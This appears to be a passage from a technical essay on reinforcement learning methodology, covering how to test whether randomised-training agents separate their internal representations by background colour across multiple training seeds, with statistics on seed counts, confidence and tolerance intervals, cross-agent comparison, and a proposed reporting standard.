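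To find out whether the information was useful, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator so they could control the differences and test each policy in 200 random trials. When the two simulators had different physics, making them look identical reduced success, and adding an explicit label for the simulator restored it. When the physics was the same, making them look identical improved success.

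The same visual difference therefore helped in one case and hurt in the other. Physics may not fully explain the benefit, because a person provided the demonstrations in one domain and a planning program provided them in the other, so the policies also had two styles of movement to imitate. A researcher could run a similar test on a reinforcement learning agent by always pairing green backgrounds with a weak motor, then removing the colour difference and adding a motor label. If the label restores the return lost by removing the colour difference, the agent had been using colour to identify the motor, and a penalty on separating activations by colour would have removed useful information.

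## Repeating the diagnosis across training seeds

The maps, separation measures and interventions described so far each concern one trained agent. A second agent, trained by the same program with a new seed, may respond to the background colour differently or not at all. Researchers have to train several agents and repeat the diagnosis on each to draw conclusions about randomised training.

### What a new training seed changes

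The training seed sets the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory moves, the starting position of each episode and the order of the background colours. In a DQN, it also determines which stored experiences go into each update. Small early differences can grow because the agent produces its own training data. For example, an agent that happens to learn balancing during a run of pale backgrounds collects many frames of an upright pole on pale colours, and its later updates draw on those frames.

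*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a framework for training agents in the Gazebo robot simulator, measured how the seed affects training on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed produced identical network weights at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds had no identical checkpoints, and their final returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish an agent, the individual that learns, from an algorithm, the process that produces agents. They compare this to animal research, where one rat's run through a maze does not support claims about its subspecies. Likewise, a map of one agent's activations describes that agent and does not support claims about the algorithm that produced it.

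Recording 5,000 states instead of 500 describes the same agent more precisely, and rerunning the embedding with new seeds shows how stable its map is, but neither shows what an agent trained from a different seed would look like. *RLiD* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language agents, similarly notes that three streams of outputs sampled from its trained models "do not substitute for independent training seeds".

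*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a precise result from one run can be misleading. It trained reasoning policies with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on the reasoning. Every run differed significantly from its own controls. But with the accuracy objective, the three effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher with only the second run would have reported a significant effect in the opposite direction to the other two. A 95% interval over the three seeds runs from about −0.20 to 0.26.

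The choice of checkpoint also matters. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the return of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, depending on the variant and task. Averaging the separation score over several late checkpoints describes an agent more reliably, but those checkpoints still count as one agent.

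### How many agents a conclusion needs

In the gridworld described earlier, 14% of randomised agents changed their route depending on an irrelevant number. Suppose the same share of cartpole runs produce a specialised agent. A single run then has an 86% chance of not producing one, and the chance that none of n independent runs does is 0.86ⁿ. The table compares this probability with those for a rarer and a more common effect.

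| Share of runs that specialise | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 14% | 86% | 47% | 22% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

Patterson and colleagues found a real example of the 5% row, in which about one DQN run in 20 did very badly on a small navigation task. A sample of ten runs that missed this failure made DQN look better and more consistent than it was. In this example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average.

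If every observed run shows a split, a confidence interval can estimate how low the share p of all runs with a split could be. The probability that n runs all show a split is pⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so the exact lower limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.025. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the Wilson interval instead and reports a lower limit of 92.9% when all 50 seeds succeed. The two methods agree at 50 runs but differ when there are only a few runs.

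| Runs, all with a split | Exact lower limit | Wilson lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 21% |
| 5 | 48% | 57% |
| 10 | 69% | 72% |
| 20 | 83% | 84% |
| 50 | 93% | 93% |

A single split map is therefore compatible with a training method that produces a split in only one run out of 40. With few runs, the exact interval is the safer choice, and a report should always name the interval method it uses. If eight out of ten runs show a split, the exact interval is 44% to 97%.

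Researchers need a yes-or-no rule for counting an agent as split, and they should choose it before seeing the scores. If they count an agent as split whenever its score exceeds 95% of its shuffled-label scores, at least one of ten agents with no real separation will be counted as split about 40% of the time. A stricter threshold makes these false positives less likely.

Training so many agents can take a lot of computing time. Dai and colleagues needed a day on one graphics card to train each of their 40 robot-arm agents, so 20 seeds in all eight conditions would have taken 160 days. In the original 40 days, they could have trained 20 agents in each of two conditions. I expect fewer conditions with more seeds to be more useful for a question about representations.

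### Why each agent needs its own map

Putting activations from ten agents on one map gives ten times as many points, but the points may cluster by agent because unit 1 in one network has no particular relation to unit 1 in another. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the entries of a network's activation vectors without changing its output.

Suppose agent A encodes tilt as (θ, 0, 0) and agent B encodes it as (0, θ, 0), whatever the background. Each agent's representation is shared across backgrounds, but on a pooled map the two agents' points form two lines that meet only near θ = 0. If the researcher recorded A on white and B on green, the lines would match the colours exactly and look like domain separation.

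Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, tested how incompatible separately trained agents are. They split CarRacing agents into an encoder (the convolutional layers) and a controller (the remaining layers), then connected encoders to controllers from other agents. They also used matched images to fit a linear map with a constant term that translates one encoder's activations into another's.

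| Encoder's training colour | Controller's training colour | Score when joined directly | Score with a fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green, different seed | 175 | 822 |
| Green | Red | 167 | 786 |

When joined directly, agents trained on the same colour were about as incompatible as agents trained on different colours, although the direct scores varied widely (standard deviations of 304 and 226). Differences in activations between a green-trained and a red-trained agent are therefore not evidence of an effect of colour. The higher scores with a fitted map suggest that the encoders had learned much the same information in different coordinates. The method worked less well in LunarLander, where the joined agents scored well below intact ones.

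An earlier method compares agents without fitting a map between them. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, replace each activation vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the vectors for a fixed set of reference images, called anchors. Reordering the units or rotating the activation space does not change this list. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that, on about 800 matched CarRacing frames, green and red versions of the same frame have low similarity when compared by their original activations and high similarity when compared by these lists.

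Relative coordinates would not make a pooled map safe for diagnosing domains, though. *R3L* compares green images with green anchors and red images with red anchors, so, like CKA, it cannot detect a reversed code. If every activation has the opposite sign on red images, the red anchors' activations are reversed too, and the cosine similarities stay the same.

### Equal returns and different networks

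Networks trained on the same task can differ by more than a change of coordinates. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a handful of distinct mechanisms behind the varied behaviour of such networks, and showed that the initial weights can determine which solution a network learns. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and training loss also developed different internal structures, but the relative independence of the units that produce a slow rhythm largely persisted across runs.

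The rhythm study used supervised learning, where every network learns from the same examples. Reinforcement learning agents can also diverge because they collect different data. These results show that different solutions are possible, but not how often randomised agents differ in their treatment of colour.

How similar two agents appear also depends on the measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that changing all distances non-linearly can lower CKA while preserving every state's nearest neighbours. They also studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it. Its output layer can undo a stretching of the hidden layer, so the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. Several of their predictions failed on trained networks outside the theory's assumptions, so the result may not hold for agents.

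In the toy layer, suppose one agent encodes tilt as θ and another as 0.1θ, and green adds 5 to a third unit that neither agent uses. The two agents always choose the same push. If different tilts are 20 apart on average in the first agent, they are 2 apart in the second, so the matched-distance ratios are 0.25 and 2.5. Because separation can differ tenfold between agents that behave identically, each agent also needs a behaviour score.

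### One separation score and one behaviour score per agent

The agent is the unit of analysis for conclusions about a training method. Each agent should contribute one separation score, such as the interaction share, and one behaviour score, such as the share of matched states in which its preferred push changes. These scores are estimated from the states, and the interval for the training method is calculated from the variation between agents.

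Suppose five agents are each tested in 500 states, and they change their push between white and green in 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 28% of them. The average is 8%. If a researcher treats all 2,500 results as independent, the 95% interval is about 7% to 9%, which contains none of the five agents' percentages. An interval over the five agents, using Student's t-distribution, runs from −6% to 22%. A negative percentage is impossible here, a sign that five scores this uneven do not suit a method that assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

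A bootstrap interval avoids that assumption. The researcher repeatedly draws five agents at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and calculates the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. But resampling cannot reveal a kind of agent that the original sample missed. *Position* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals often fail with small samples. It recommends at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment for comparisons among many algorithms.

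That recommendation is hard to meet, and a comparison of two training methods may need fewer seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the chance of statistical errors. By the usual t-test calculation, 17 agents per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between methods of one standard deviation across agents. With five agents per method, the difference must be about two standard deviations for the same chance of detection. These figures assume bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, so they can be too optimistic if training occasionally produces a specialised agent.

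*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises two influential studies of the problem. Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the seed and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that, on a set of Atari games with limited training, comparing single averages from five runs per task produced false positives more than half the time. They proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging.

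The interquartile mean is a poor fit for this diagnosis. In the example, it drops the highest and lowest scores, which leaves an average of 3.3% and removes the only agent that reacts strongly to colour. Patterson and colleagues consider the measure most useful across collections of tasks, where very easy or nearly impossible tasks can distort an average. They warn that it can hide real failures on a single task.

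They also distinguish confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the number of runs grows. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains a given share of individual agents, so it is more relevant to someone who will use only one agent. Without assumptions about the distribution, the range between the lowest and highest of ten scores covers only about 61% of future agents with 95% confidence. Covering 90% with the same confidence takes 46 agents.

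Paired scores from several agents can also show whether separation and behaviour are correlated. This requires more than a handful of agents, because with five a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.63 for ten. Researchers should calculate the correlation within each training method, since pooling methods can produce a correlation even when none exists within either method.

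### Training seeds in the two worked examples

Slaoui and colleagues averaged the spread of the cartpole agents' value estimates over 10 training seeds, and the seed is the right unit of analysis. They reported 95% intervals for the training curves but only averages for the spread.

The randomised agents' average of 6.2 could come from ten agents that are all close to 6. It could also come from eight agents at 3.7, the regularised agents' average, and two at 16.2, in which case the problem would be occasional bad runs. We can't tell which from the pink-and-green map, because Slaoui and colleagues don't say how they chose it. Reporting how many of the ten agents had split maps would have been much more informative.

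Dai and colleagues reported a measure of spread for the main success rates but not for the entanglement scores, and they did not specify in the table whether these scores come from one agent or from all five in a condition. The small difference for Jaco agents without joint input could easily be within the variation between training seeds.

Several other analyses, including the removal of single filters and the resetting of layers, used only the best of the five agents. On average, the best of five ranks above 83% of agents trained the same way. The best randomised Jaco agent without joint input failed on about 20% of targets, compared with an average of 35% for its group. The finding that every layer mattered in this condition therefore comes from one unusually successful agent. The test that froze the recurrent state is stronger in this respect because it covered all the agents.

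The comparison of convolutional filters has a different problem, which is that its statistical test treats filters as independent even though those in the same network develop together. Dai and colleagues pooled the filters of all randomised agents and those of all other agents, then compared the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their reported values imply about 960 first-layer filters in each group of 20 agents.

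Even a weak correlation between filters from the same agent could change the result. If the correlation is 0.1, the 960 filters carry roughly as much information as 960 / (1 + 47 × 0.1) ≈ 168 independent ones. The p-value for the difference in filter size in the first layer would then rise from 0.014 to about 0.8. The difference in spatial structure in that layer is larger, and its p-value would still be only about 0.00005. Averaging the filters within each agent and comparing 20 averages with 20 would avoid guessing the correlation.

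### A reporting standard

Choosing a map after seeing the results can make a rare pattern look typical. If 14% of agents specialise, ten runs include at least one specialised agent 78% of the time, so a researcher who wants a split map will usually find one. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can introduce this kind of bias without noticing when they select which seeds to report. The following standard makes that selection visible.

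1. Before training, fix the number of seeds, the checkpoints to record, the threshold for a split and the rule for choosing any single map.
2. Show a small map for every agent, with the same states, colours and embedding settings, and label it with the seed and the agent's return.
3. If a larger map is needed, show the agent with the median separation score.
4. List each agent's return in every domain, its separation score and its behaviour score, then give the averages with intervals over seeds.
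5. Include failed runs in the maps, the list and the main averages.

Patterson and colleagues use a similar median rule to choose a learning curve. With an even number of agents, the researcher also has to specify which of the two middle agents to show. When *RLiD* selects among training recipes by average success over declared seeds, it likewise breaks exact ties by an order fixed beforehand. If there are too many agents for one page, a researcher can show the maps for agents at evenly spaced ranks of the separation score and put the remaining maps in an appendix.

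Each agent's return should be reported alongside its robustness result, because a failed agent can look robust. A cartpole agent that always pushes right has learned nothing useful, but its share of changed pushes is zero because it takes the same action on every background. If randomisation makes failure more common, excluding failed agents makes the method look more reliable than it is. A second average without them can still be useful if the researcher sets the failure threshold in advance and reports how many agents were removed.
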